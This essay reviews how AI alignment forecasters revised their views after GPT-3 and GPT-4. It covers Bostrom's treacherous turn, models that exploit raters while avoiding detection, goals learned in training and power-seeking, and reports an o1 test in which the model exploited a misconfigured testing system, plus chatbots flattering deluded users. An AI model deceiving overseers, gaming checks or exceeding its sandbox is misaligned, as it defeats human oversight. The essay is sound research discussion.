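Christiano's 2023 retrospective gives the most detail about the route to capability. He had feared that RL over longer horizons would greatly improve performance and make alignment harder. He called his revised view of RL the biggest change in his thinking that mattered for alignment. One commenter later asked whether reasoning models, which developers train with much more RL, meant that he had been less wrong than he thought.

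In the fall of 2018, he had also made numerical forecasts about transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He shared them at the time and looked them up again for his comment. He gave a 7.5% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2028 through short-horizon RL, meaning training in which each reward covers fewer than 5,000 words and comes from human feedback or some other easily obtained signal, not from long-term results. He gave another 7.5% to a slower version, in which models trained this way would be smart enough by 2028, but the engineering work of training them and fitting them into research would delay the transformation by another five to ten years.

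The two cases don't overlap, so together they come to 15%, or about one chance in seven. Both require far more than a good chatbot, so this is not the chance he gave to language models succeeding as they have. He also gave no figure in that comment for the other routes, so the 15% doesn't show whether he thought imitation and short-horizon RL more likely than long-horizon RL to produce transformative AI by 2028. Christiano believed he had probably put more weight on imitation and short-horizon RL than almost anyone else in machine learning. That may be true, but few others wrote down a number to compare with his.

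In a 2015 post he did predict that agents built from language models would work well, an idea many people now associate with recent models. He later thought the post's main mistake was to put too much weight on splitting a job into pieces and handing them to separate copies of the model. To plan a conference, for example, one copy might have handled the budget, another the venue, and a third might have checked their work. In practice, a model could often do well by writing out its reasoning step by step in a single text.

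Rohin Shah's account, also from 2023, describes a different surprise. Besides thinking that safety researchers had to construct a utility function, he at first doubted that ordinary deep learning would lead to general AI, because he expected it to generalize badly to new situations. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, made him question this view in June 2018. He was "extremely surprised" that it worked, and also surprised by how simple its methods were. In particular, it did not use hierarchical RL, in which one part of a system sets subgoals for another. Shah spent months thinking this over and was still publicly sceptical of deep learning that December. By around mid-2019 he had reached roughly the views he still held in 2023.

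The system that changed Shah's mind about deep learning was a game-playing program trained by RL, and he gave up the utility-function picture before GPT-3 existed. He had come to think that AI systems would probably learn, through ordinary training, many of the same concepts that people use, so nobody would have to write human values out as a formula. His case doesn't fit well with the claim that language models forced safety researchers to abandon the older picture. The success of simple methods at large scale persuaded him, and the game-playing program was his first evidence of it.

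### The form: no goal of its own

One group of questions in the 2016 survey came close to the picture of AI as an optimizer. Grace and colleagues showed respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Like the example of the robot and the vase, it concerns a machine whose objective leaves out some things people care about. Russell argued that the machine will often push those things to extreme values if that helps the objective even slightly. Of the respondents, 70% thought this was at least a moderately important problem, and 11% said it wasn't a real one. But 63% thought it less valuable to work on now than other problems in the field.

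Some respondents may have expected the first capable machines to be optimizers of this kind. Others may have thought such machines were possible but a long way off, which would explain why so many put the problem aside. No survey question distinguished between these views, so the answers can't show how many researchers would have been surprised by a capable system without a lasting goal.

A few people noticed almost at once that language models didn't fit the expected form of powerful AI. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, the model often lost coherence after a few paragraphs. But within days a LessWrong user called Gurkenglas posted *Implications of GPT-2*, which suggested that a later model might write one side of a conversation well enough to pass as human. Users could then have it play an AI safety researcher, and run many such researchers on the alignment problem. Gurkenglas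 pointed out that this would be a source of superintelligence that didn't automatically lead to utility maximizers, and that it didn't look like Drexler's AI services either.

In the summer of 2020, after OpenAI had published GPT-3, another user of the forum asked whether the existing work on AI alignment was relevant to GPT at all, a question nobody would have needed to ask about AlphaZero. The two posts show that people on the forum saw the mismatch while it was new, but not how many saw it or how many had expected something different. They are still better evidence than later recollections, because the writers didn't yet know what language models would become.

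### How easily people could instruct them

In an old thought experiment of Yudkowsky's, you ask a wish-granting machine to get your mother out of a burning building. It blows the building up, which gets her out but kills her, because you didn't specify that she should survive. In the 2023 LessWrong discussion that Barnett joined, another participant wrote that failures of this kind no longer seemed a major worry, and that when GPT-4 misunderstood a request, a person would often have been confused by it too.

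Earlier models were much worse at following instructions, because after pretraining alone a model continues a request as if it were part of a document. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a list of similar requests about gravity, relativity and other subjects. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that RLHF had largely fixed this. People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Surprisingly, this took fairly little extra training compared with the enormous amount needed to produce the abilities themselves.

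Christiano says this did not surprise him. In his writing from 2014 to 2020, he repeatedly argued that AI systems would be good at predicting which actions people approve of long before they were dangerous. He therefore didn't expect an AI to kill everyone through failing to understand that people would object. He mainly worried about machines whose proposals are too clever for people to judge, and machines that behave well only until it is safe for them to stop. He wrote that by 2017 he expected RLHF to work pretty well with language models. He admitted that he hadn't made this clear in public, though it had influenced his choice of research and his discussions inside OpenAI.

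He also claimed credit for having warned in 2016 that the first sign of serious trouble would probably be systems that misbehave when someone deliberately feeds them misleading input. This fits what happened to chatbots. They are easy to instruct, including for ill-intentioned users, and their makers have struggled to stop users from talking them out of their rules.

Machine learning researchers in general were less sure. Grace and colleagues asked how difficult Russell's problem was compared with other problems in the field. About a third of respondents thought it was harder, 42% as hard, and about a quarter easier. Chatbots are evidence that it is easier in today's systems, but Russell's argument was about highly advanced AI, so the other respondents may still be right.

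### Forecasts on record and forecasts remembered

The survey results, the benchmark forecasts and the two forum posts date from before the outcomes they are used to judge. So does the 2018 judgement by Leike and colleagues that imitation was unlikely to compete in the longer term. The accounts by Christiano, Shah and Barnett date from 2023, when the capabilities of language models were already well known. Christiano made his two estimates of 7.5% in 2018 but described them publicly in his 2023 comment.

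People who know how something turned out tend to remember having thought it more likely than they did. All three men were also in an argument about who deserved credit. Barnett had accused alignment researchers of rewriting their record, and Christiano and Shah were explaining their own. People whose forecasts were badly wrong can also stay out of such a discussion, so those who take part aren't a random selection of those who made forecasts.

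Both men were aware of this. Shah warned that he had made his change of mind sound much tidier than it was. He thought that at times he would probably have played down the old worry about utility functions and still defended research projects built around it, for other reasons. Christiano expected his reading of his old posts to be biased, and invited others to find passages that contradicted it. Their admissions of error are more reliable than their claims of success, because they had no obvious reason to invent a mistake, so Christiano's statement that he was wrong about RL is strong evidence. His statement that he privately expected RLHF to work with language models is weaker evidence, but he did co-write the 2017 paper that tried out the method on a simulated robot, and he later led the team that applied it to language.

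Fewer people have admitted being wrong about the timing of language ability, although MIRI researchers are among those who have.

### How far the surprise should move someone

Probability theory gives a rule for how much a forecaster should learn from a surprise. Suppose that in 2018 a person put 70% on the view that the first broadly capable systems would be goal-pursuing agents, and 30% on the view that they would be whatever developers could most easily train on existing data. Suppose the person also thought that models without a stable goal, which did in fact come first, had a 20% chance of doing so under the first view and a 70% chance under the second.

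The person multiplies the confidence in each view by the chance it gave to what happened:

Agent forecast: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
Rival: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

The two products add up to 0.35, and the agent forecast's share is 0.14 ÷ 0.35 = 0.4, so the person's confidence should fall from 70% to 40%. This is a large change, but it doesn't come close to refuting the forecast, because the person had always allowed some chance of language models.

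Suppose the same person was also 70% confident that any sufficiently powerful system would be an agent, whatever came before it. If the chance of language models coming first was the same whether or not this claim was true, say 35%, the products are 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245 and 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105. The first is 70% of the total, so the person's confidence shouldn't change. A defender of the older picture whose forecast about the first systems was wrong can therefore consistently keep the claim about the most powerful ones.

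The result depends most on the 20%, which is also the number hindsight most easily alters. If the person now remembers having given language models an even chance, the first product becomes 0.35, and confidence in the agent forecast falls only to about 62% instead of 40%. That difference comes entirely from a memory nobody can check, so a probability written down in 2018, even one as hard to interpret as Christiano's, is more useful than a confident recollection from 2023.

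The claim about powerful systems may not be as safe as the calculation suggests, either. Confidence in it stays at 70% only if the claim had no bearing on what would come first, and for many people it did. Someone who thought that intelligence and agency were nearly the same thing would have expected both early and late systems to be agents. Suppose this person had given language models a 30% chance of coming first if the claim was true and 45% if it was false. The products are then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135, so confidence in the claim falls from 70% to about 61%. Someone who believed the claim for Gwern's economic reason, that businesses will prefer programs that act on their own, had much less reason to change their mind. That argument is about what people will build once they can, so it is compatible with tools arriving first.

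## How forecasters who reason from goals revised their views

After GPT-3 and GPT-4, most forecasters who reason from goals changed their expectations about the first capable AI systems but kept their claim about very powerful ones. They gave different reasons, and each leads to a different prediction.

### What MIRI conceded

Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, made the plainest admission. He wrote that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for example before it could match people at general science. He called this "an update to some of our models of AI." Matthew Barnett quotes the remark in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), a LessWrong post that drew long replies from Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Soares.

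Barnett also found a 2010 exchange in which a forum user wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied that he would try to remember the line. A commenter in the 2023 thread pointed out that the user had compared the gap to the few decades chess programs took to get from making legal moves to beating grandmasters. With that much time allowed, the forecast hasn't failed yet, although the quoted line alone seems to predict that superintelligence would follow almost immediately once machines understood language.

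Bensinger thought the early arrival of language ability was weak evidence of how hard it would be to align a superintelligence with human wishes. He divided the problem into a larger part, making a very powerful AI pursue any particular goal its makers choose, and a smaller part, choosing the right goal. He argued that good language skills would be a reason for optimism only if MIRI had once believed poor language skills were much of the difficulty, and he challenged readers to find anyone there saying so.

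He also asked how language ability would help in practice. Another participant suggested making an AI system reason in written English so that people could read its thinking. MIRI had already shown interest in this with its Visible Thoughts Project, a 2021 plan to collect examples of written-out thinking for training models. Bensinger agreed that language models made new research of this kind possible, but he didn't think it solved a major part of the problem.

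In the thread, Yudkowsky called the success of deep learning a "huge update against alignment success", because people can't see how a trained network reaches its results. He called language models "a small update in favor", because sentences in a human language might become an essential part of a machine's thinking. He was not much reassured by their sensible answers to moral questions. He would want a superintelligence to have goals such as accepting correction and having little impact on the world, and he thought people's writing doesn't teach these because people don't have them as values. Someone objected that people do write about such ideas, since "keep doing what these people tell you" is an ordinary instruction.

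The success of deep learning made Yudkowsky much more pessimistic, and language models offset only a little of that. His reason was that neural networks are opaque, which has little to do with whether chatbots have goals. His argument would be weaker if researchers learned to read a network's aims from its internal workings, or if the reasoning that models write down proved a reliable guide to what they do. A critic in the thread argued that engineers can already inspect and change every number in a network. Another participant answered that engineers still don't understand how those numbers produce an answer.

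### Wanting as part of competence

MIRI's forecasters also had to explain why such capable systems seemed to want so little. In November 2023 Soares observed that language models were also poor at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and argued that the two facts were nearly the same fact:

1. A long task in a complicated world keeps running into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
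2. A system will complete such tasks reliably only if it keeps finding ways around the obstacles and returning to its target.
3. A system that does this "wants" the target in a behavioural sense, whatever is or isn't happening inside it.
4. So AI systems will want things more as they get better at long tasks.

His example was a chess program, which steers the game towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, without needing to feel anything about winning.

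Soares's argument changes when AI systems are expected to develop goals, but not what he expects very powerful systems to be like. On his account, a system can have broad knowledge without wanting much, and the wanting comes with the ability to carry out long projects. The argument would fail if AI systems completed months of difficult, unpredictable work without steering persistently towards any result, but that is hard to imagine, because finishing such work already looks like persistent steering.

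Christiano asked in the comments how language models could fail to want things in this sense, since a model prompted to achieve something will suggest ways around obstacles. But that is only weak goal-directedness, because the aim comes from the prompt. The danger MIRI describes requires an aim that lasts and that nobody intended, and the argument leaves open whether models will have one.

Yudkowsky and Soares try to supply this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Soares explained the argument in a 2025 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* He argued that developers "grow" an AI by adjusting an enormous network until it performs well, and don't understand what they end up with. Many different inner drives could produce the same good performance in training, so the network is likely to end up with drives that merely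 overlapped with the developers' wishes. Once it is capable enough to create new options for itself, he argued, the overlap will disappear.

The main analogy is human evolution. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat fairly well because their choice of foods was limited. An observer might have noticed them going to great lengths for honeycomb, but the mismatch between taste and nutrition became obvious only when people could manufacture biscuits. Human tastes are also oddly specific. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* notes that people like ice cream frozen but not melted, although ice cream played no part in natural selection. The essay contrasts this with preferring whatever food one calculates will help one's genes.

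The book's example of persistence is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a server and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the server had failed to start. The model found a badly configured part of the testing system, used it to start the server and had the server print the text. It was still doing its assigned task, so the case is much stronger evidence that capable systems work around obstacles than that they acquire aims of their own.

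Soares says the helpfulness of present chatbots is "not evidence either way", because a model with the right values would be helpful, and so would a model whose odd drives happened to coincide with helpfulness in training. He therefore looks at unusual cases. Asked in the abstract what to do for a user who shows signs of psychosis, chatbots answer that the person should get some sleep. In long real conversations, some of them have instead encouraged the delusions, even though their makers tried to stop it. Soares takes this as a sign that the models pursue something like the user's approval.

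A data-based forecaster would expect the same cases without assuming that the model has any inner drive. Raters approved of flattering answers, so training strengthened flattery, and a long conversation with a deluded person is unlike most of the training. Soares partly accepts this. He told the interviewer that the training data left it ambiguous whether the model should help people or flatter them, and that it is hard to distinguish choosing a bad target from missing a target. So the psychosis cases show that developers can't fully control their models, but they don't help us decide between his theory and the data-based one.

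Critics have also attacked the analogy between AI training and natural selection. Christiano has argued that animal breeding is a better comparison, because breeders choose the traits they want and keep checking the results. He thinks people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly throughout the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these people kept running the breeding carefully, he finds it plausible that the method would fail only far beyond present human abilities. Other critics object that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike its training, and that a theory which discounts all of this can't be tested.

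That complaint is too strong, because the theory does predict something observable before any catastrophe. If a lack of options is hiding a model's odd drives, its departures from what its developers wanted should grow as it gains abilities and freedom to act. If the departures instead shrink steadily, even in systems that could benefit from them, Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident in the theory. They could still fairly say that a superintelligence is a larger step than any tested so far.

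### Whether GPT-4 had solved part of the problem

The most discussed criticism of MIRI is Barnett's 2023 argument. He claimed that MIRI had treated two things as difficult. The first was obtaining a usable function that gives the value of any outcome about as well as an ordinary person could judge it, which MIRI called value identification or value specification. The second was making an AI care about maximizing that function. Many readers misunderstood him as claiming that MIRI had expected AI to be incapable of understanding human values.

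An AI that merely understands human values doesn't supply a function for judging outcomes, because it might lie about those values or refuse to answer. Barnett argues that anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible reply. A programmer could therefore have a machine consult such a model instead of writing out the values by hand, as earlier programmers would have had to.

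To show that MIRI had thought this problem was hard, Barnett quotes a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed Mickey Mouse in the film *Fantasia*. Mickey enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the workshop. Suppose the broom's utility function is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. If the broom is 99% sure that the cauldron is full, its expected utility is 0.99. Another bucket might raise that to 0.999, and flooding doesn't reduce the broom's utility, so it has a reason to keep pouring. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. He said the first difficulty was that the function left out everything else Mickey cared about, but GPT-4 could easily say that a flooded workshop is a bad result.

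Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what it prefers. Soares pointed to his own paper on value learning, which had drawn the same distinction. Barnett answered that they were refuting a claim he had explicitly disowned. He argued that GPT-4's good answers reflect more than passive understanding, because it also carries out what people mean.

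Another reply from MIRI's side was that "phone a random stranger and ask what is good" is also a very short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. A participant objected that a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be built into the system and share all the information it uses. That objection seems right, but it only shows that a language model would be a more convenient adviser, and the system would still need the goal of following its advice.

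Soares then gave a better reason for doubting that GPT-4 had supplied the missing function. He argued that answering ordinary moral questions as well as a person does is different from naming something that stays good when a superintelligence pursues it as hard as it can. For example, a machine that seeks whatever people approve of could create situations that only look wonderful to them. Barnett asked whether ordinary people could name such a thing either, since otherwise MIRI was demanding more of GPT-4 than of humanity. Soares conceded that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing the machine at whatever they would want after proper reflection. He thought this was probably the right answer to the problem most people notice first, but he expected GPT's imperfect model of human reflection to be a much worse target, because small errors in it would lead to large differences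 in outcome.

Barnett asked for an example of something a person can do that a model won't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text written up to 1990, or on text that excludes everything his own community wrote, and then asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next models to invent the idea of indirection. He said this would only partly test the relevant ability, but it is one of the few observations that anyone in the dispute named in advance.

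How much Barnett's point should matter depends on the size of the part he thinks is nearly solved. Suppose survival requires both a good specification and an AI that cares about it, and a forecaster gives the first a 50% chance and the second 10%. The chance of both is then 5%. If the forecaster raises the first figure to 90% because of GPT-4, the total rises only to 9%. Soares put the choice of goal at less than a fifth of the problem, so he could accept most of Barnett's argument and hardly change his conclusion. The argument would change it much only if good behaviour were also evidence that the AI cares about the specification.

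Barnett is right that MIRI's talks presented specification as a serious obstacle, and his quotations are hard to read any other way. His guess about the reason also fits Bensinger's admission that MIRI expected machines to understand language only just before general AI arrived, too late to use that understanding in building it. But the quotations also show that MIRI warned about both obstacles, since Soares's 2017 talk discussed how to learn the objective and how to connect it properly to the machine that pursues it.

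Soares also said he had told people at an AI company in late 2021 or early 2022 that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. A reviewer pointed out that GPT-3 was already available by then, so this doesn't show what he would have predicted in 2015.

A year later, Barnett blamed his own careless wording for some of the confusion and restated the argument more simply. Around 2015, he wrote, people on LessWrong commonly imagined that programmers would give an AI a goal and that it would follow the goal rigidly to a disastrous extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. One reviewer called the post extremely important but said the discussion had failed to make progress. Another wrote that "we" had changed our minds between about 2007 and 2023 and should admit it. Barnett's claim about present systems would be weaker if, as models took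 on longer jobs, they began to follow the letter of ordinary requests in ways that hurt their users. The coding agents that rewrote "equals" are a small example of this.

### Bostrom's weak and cooperative AI

MIRI's defenders also cite Bostrom's story of AI systems that become more reliable as they become more intelligent. People in the story conclude that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is". Researchers then test a more general AI in a closed environment, where it behaves well, and they release it. Once it is powerful enough, it stops cooperating, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

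He described two ways this could happen. An AI might behave well on purpose while it is weak, because it expects to get more of what it wants by waiting. Or it might behave well without any such plan. In his example, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and at first it can do this only by pleasing him in ordinary ways. When it becomes intelligent enough, it discovers that it could put electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain. Its goal has not changed, and its earlier good behaviour was sincere.

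This second possibility matters more for language models, because almost nobody thinks GPT-4 was following a secret long-term plan. Barnett said this himself in a separate exchange. He added that Bostrom's reassuring early systems were narrow machines such as cars, whereas language models are general. They can explain what an off switch is and what using it would do, and by default they still don't try to prevent its use. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had worked at OpenAI, replied that GPT-4 might resemble the AI with the sponsor. Its values could be close enough to ours to be harmless now and still go wrong if its intelligence increased greatly.

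Suppose a forecaster is undecided between the theory that a chatbot has the values its makers wanted and the theory that it has drives which merely overlap with them. If good behaviour at this level of ability is 90% likely on either theory, observing it changes nothing, and the forecaster stays at 50%. This is Soares's position. If it is 90% likely on the first theory but only 60% likely on the second, confidence in the first should rise to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. Bostrom's passage is a reason to keep the two likelihoods close together, but it doesn't make them equal, since an AI with the wrong drives could easily have shown them earlier.

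Kokotajlo accepted that the evidence should move people somewhat. He said nobody had known whether AI would acquire agency before knowledge of the world, perhaps through a series of harder and harder video games, or knowledge before agency. If agency had come first, a system that began to seem friendly might already have been plotting. Knowledge came first, which gave researchers time to study the systems and a chance to use weaker models to supervise stronger ones. He had become more hopeful about the technical problem, though he attributed less than half of that change to language models. He also expected to have less time to solve it, and still put the chance of catastrophe above 50%.

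Barnett and Kokotajlo had a testable disagreement about whether models would stay easy to correct as they became more agentic. Barnett predicted that within a few years, with 10 to 1,000 times as much computing power, models would be significantly more agentic and about as easy to correct as before. Kokotajlo thought that present training methods would probably not keep much more agentic systems correctable, although they might. Evidence that models increasingly resist correction as they take on longer tasks would count against Barnett. Kokotajlo's worry would be weaker if models became far more agentic and stayed easy to correct.

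Another participant who agreed with MIRI's account of its own history suggested a different test. He agreed that current language models care about users' preferences and about their own rules, but said the problem had always been making powerful systems care robustly. He would change his mind if developers built models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules, without adding separate filters on inputs and outputs.

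### Rebuilding the argument for language models

Other forecasters rebuilt the argument for systems trained in the new way. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann first circulated *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. They assumed that developers would pretrain a large network on existing data and then tune it by RLHF on a wide range of computer tasks. The risk then arises in stages:

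1. Human raters make mistakes, so the network sometimes earns reward for work that only looks good.
2. As the network learns what it is and how people train and check it, which the authors call situational awareness, it can exploit those mistakes more selectively and avoid getting caught.
3. Training on many tasks gives the network internal goals that carry over to new situations. Some of these were reliably associated with reward but aren't what the developers wanted.
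4. Some of the goals are broad, covering long periods or large parts of the world. A network with such goals has Bostrom's instrumental reasons to gain power and to behave well while people are still deciding whether to release it.

A bookkeeping assistant illustrates the difference from older arguments, because its developers never write down a goal for it. Its raters approve of accounts that balance, sometimes including ones that balance because the assistant hid a discrepancy. The assistant might learn to care about correct accounts, accounts that look correct, or approval, and all three goals would earn nearly the same reward. The authors therefore replaced the explicit objective with one that the network learns. They didn't need to assume that the network maximizes expected utility, but they still applied instrumental convergence to networks that acquire broad goals.

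The argument is weakest at its third and fourth stages. Raters' mistakes are well documented, and a model trained on text about AI can easily learn facts about its own situation. But a network could exploit its raters through narrow habits without ever forming a goal that reaches beyond the present task. If models trained much longer in this way still showed no such goals, the second half of the argument would lose most of its support, though the first half would still explain why assistants are unreliable.

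This kind of rebuilding leaves goal-based forecasters open to a charge of drift, meaning that their arguments keep changing while their conclusion stays the same. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has one of the best defences, because he wrote his premises down early. In a report he circulated in April 2021, he asked how likely it was that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and gave a probability to each step, assuming the earlier ones:

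| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build advanced AI that plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause great damage | 65% |
| The damage grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
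| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The list mentions neither RL nor a written utility function. Carlsmith treats agency as a premise about what developers will want to build, and he gives that premise a one-in-five chance of being false. He thought planning systems would be useful, might be the easiest kind to train for some purposes and might even emerge unintended. A chatbot with no lasting goals is some evidence that planning won't emerge unintended, but almost no evidence that planning systems wouldn't be useful. Carlsmith can legitimately keep the argument after losing one of these reasons if he lowers the probability accordingly. It would count against his view if companies spent a decade getting most of the value of advanced AI from systems that don't plan.

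He has also revised his view of what safety requires. In a 2025 essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, he accepted that AI systems may well have strange inner motives, but argued that they could still be safe if they follow instructions in the situations that matter, especially those where they could seize power. He therefore thinks the evolution analogy is not enough to support their book's conclusion. In his view, a strange motive is fatal only if it leads a system to rebel when rebellion is possible, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect almost any strange motive to lead to rebellion once the system is powerful enough.

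### Betting on a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, agrees that the older picture describes language models badly, but he thinks they are the wrong systems to judge it by. In a two-part essay from June 2025, he predicted that superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI that works more like a human brain, learning continually and using RL to plan towards outcomes it expects to be rewarding.

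Byrnes argues that a language model pretrained on text in which people respond to insults with apologies becomes more likely to apologize itself, because it predicts and produces text by the same operation. A person who watches someone apologize learns what that person tends to do, but copies it only if they see a reason to. Byrnes concludes that language models inherit much of their decent behaviour directly from human text, and that a brain-like AI would not. Its programmers would have to write a reward function, and he expects this to bring back the old problem of an AI that does what it was literally told instead of what they meant.

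Byrnes changed his view very little, since his forecast was never about language models and their good behavior gives him almost no reason for optimism. But his argument depends on a technology that nobody has built. It would fail if systems descended from language models became able to do original science and run large projects by themselves, with no need for a new kind of AI. In a less clear-cut outcome, developers might add so much RL to language models that his warning applies to them without a change of paradigm.

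After ChatGPT's release, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, shortened his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years and began warning about systems with goals of their own. In February 2025, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both the theories and the answers would come with estimates of their uncertainty.

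Ordinary language models don't meet this description, in Bengio's view, because they learn to imitate people and may pick up human aims such as self-preservation along with human knowledge. A Scientist AI would treat a sentence as evidence. If a web page claims that a chemical is harmless, an imitator learns to write such claims, while a Scientist AI would estimate how likely the claim is to be true. It could also guard other systems by estimating the probability that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and blocking the action if that probability is above a chosen limit, such as 1 in 10,000.

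Bengio thus accepts the older argument about agents and also concludes from language models that prediction alone can achieve a lot. His proposal develops the older ideas of the oracle and the advisory tool, and it has the same difficulties. Anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and following its recommendations. Gwern's economic argument also applies, since a company that wants work done has reason to prefer a system that does it to one that only advises. Bengio's hope would be weakened most if predictors trained only for accuracy began shaping their answers to influence what happened next, because that would show that a system can have goals even when its training objective doesn't include any.

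## How forecasters who reason from training data built and revised their views

Bengio feared that a predictor might begin to shape its answers to influence what happened next. In September 2022 a writer known as Janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, argued in the essay *Simulators* that pretraining gives a language model no reason to do this. Janus reasoned from how developers train these models and concluded that they didn't fit any of the older categories of agent, oracle and tool.

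### One network, many characters

Janus had not predicted capable language models either. In the essay, Janus recalls enjoying the small networks of 2015 that wrote garbled Shakespeare letter by letter, without asking what would happen if they kept getting better at prediction. Janus called this a "Huge mistake!" and corrected it only after seeing GPT-3. So this way of forecasting began largely as an attempt to explain a system that already existed, and its fit with GPT-3 doesn't count as a successful prediction.

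Janus's main claim was that language models separate the policy from the agent. In an RL agent like AlphaZero the two are the same, because every move the network recommends serves one player's attempt to win. A language model is also a policy, but whatever acts like an agent is a character in the text. Janus called the network a simulator, and the characters and processes it produces simulacra. The laws of physics govern every movement of a student's pen in an exam, but the student's failure is not a failure of physics. Similarly, a wrong answer from GPT-3 shows how one character did, and a different prompt may draw the right answer from the same network.

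Suppose a user types: "Ana wanted to sell the family mill before winter, and her brother Luis was determined to keep it. That evening they sat down to settle the matter." A good model will write strong arguments for selling when Ana speaks and for keeping the mill when Luis speaks. The same network writes both and has no stake in the outcome. If people like Ana get their way in 60 of every 100 such stories in the training text, the loss is lowest when the model gives that ending a probability of about 0.6, rather than the 1 Ana would choose.

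Janus used the name "prediction orthogonality thesis" for the general principle that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of competence up to the model's own limit. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent agent can have a strange goal. Under Janus's thesis, a single network can simulate several agents with incompatible goals, even within one scene, and stop simulating any of them when the scene ends.

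Gwern had remarked that people who use GPT-3 for long enough come to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus thought the agent was an unsupported extra hypothesis. An agent that cared about predicting text would want text that was easier to predict, would try to improve itself and would resist being switched off. But pretraining never judges the model's output by its consequences.

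The philosopher David Chalmers had said something similar in 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared. He wrote that it "does not look much like an agent" and compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed the idea into an account of chatbots as role players. One of their examples is twenty questions, in which a player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot can answer without having settled on any object, and if the user regenerates the final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. The three concluded that the model holds many possible characters open at once and narrows them down as the conversation goes on.

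Language models can still do harm. A scam letter does the same damage whether or not the model that wrote it wants money. Shanahan and his co-authors made the same point about chatbots that play an AI afraid of being shut down, particularly if the chatbot can send emails or use other tools. Some theorists who fear other kinds of AI have argued that AIs that imitate people pose no threat of extinction. That is plausible for a system that accurately copies ordinary people, but under the prediction orthogonality thesis a model could also simulate fictional villains and characters more capable than anyone in the training text. Janus pointed to a system that had trained on random behaviour and, when prompted for high scores, performed far better than its examples. This counts against one reason Leike and colleagues gave in 2018 for expecting imitation to fall behind, which was that a perfect imitator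 is only as good as the people it imitates.

### Reward as the size of a step

Janus reasoned about pretraining, whereas Alex Turner, who had proposed penalizing side effects in *Worrying about the Vase*, challenged the usual picture of RL. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he defined a reward optimizer as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. He denied that RL would normally produce one.

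His reason comes from what reward does in the common family of RL methods that researchers call policy gradients. After each action, the training program changes the network as follows:

new θ = θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a)

Here θ (theta) is the network's adjustable parameters, α (alpha) is the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change, and R is the reward. π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction to nudge the parameters to make that action more likely.

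Suppose a tidying robot has only one parameter, θ, and picks up a piece of trash with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 the probability is 50%, and the gradient for picking up the trash is 0.5. If the robot picks it up, a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 1 raise θ to 0.05 and the probability to about 51.2%. A reward of 2 would raise it to 52.5%, and a reward of 0 would leave it at 50%. Doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Training programs usually subtract a typical reward before each update. If the typical reward were 1.5, a reward of 1 would make the robot slightly less likely to pick up trash.

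In this calculation the training program uses reward after the robot acts to decide how far to move θ, and the robot never receives it as something it can see or want. Turner described reward as something that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Rewarding the robot for tidying strengthens whatever led it to tidy, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot later learns that a button delivers reward, it can work out that pressing the button would train it to press the button more, but nothing it has learned so far gives it a reason to want that.

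One objection is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner answered that it selects equally for everything that correlates with reward. The agent that kept gathering keys it couldn't use fits this account. Turner himself cited human evolution, as Yudkowsky and Soares later did.

Turner admitted that he had believed the view he was attacking, even after a doctorate on the theory of RL. He corrected a statement about what reward reinforces in November 2022, and in September 2023 he narrowed the essay's scope to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. More important for present systems, he had said from the start that he had not analysed what happens when developers pretrain a language model and then apply RL to it, which is how they make current assistants.

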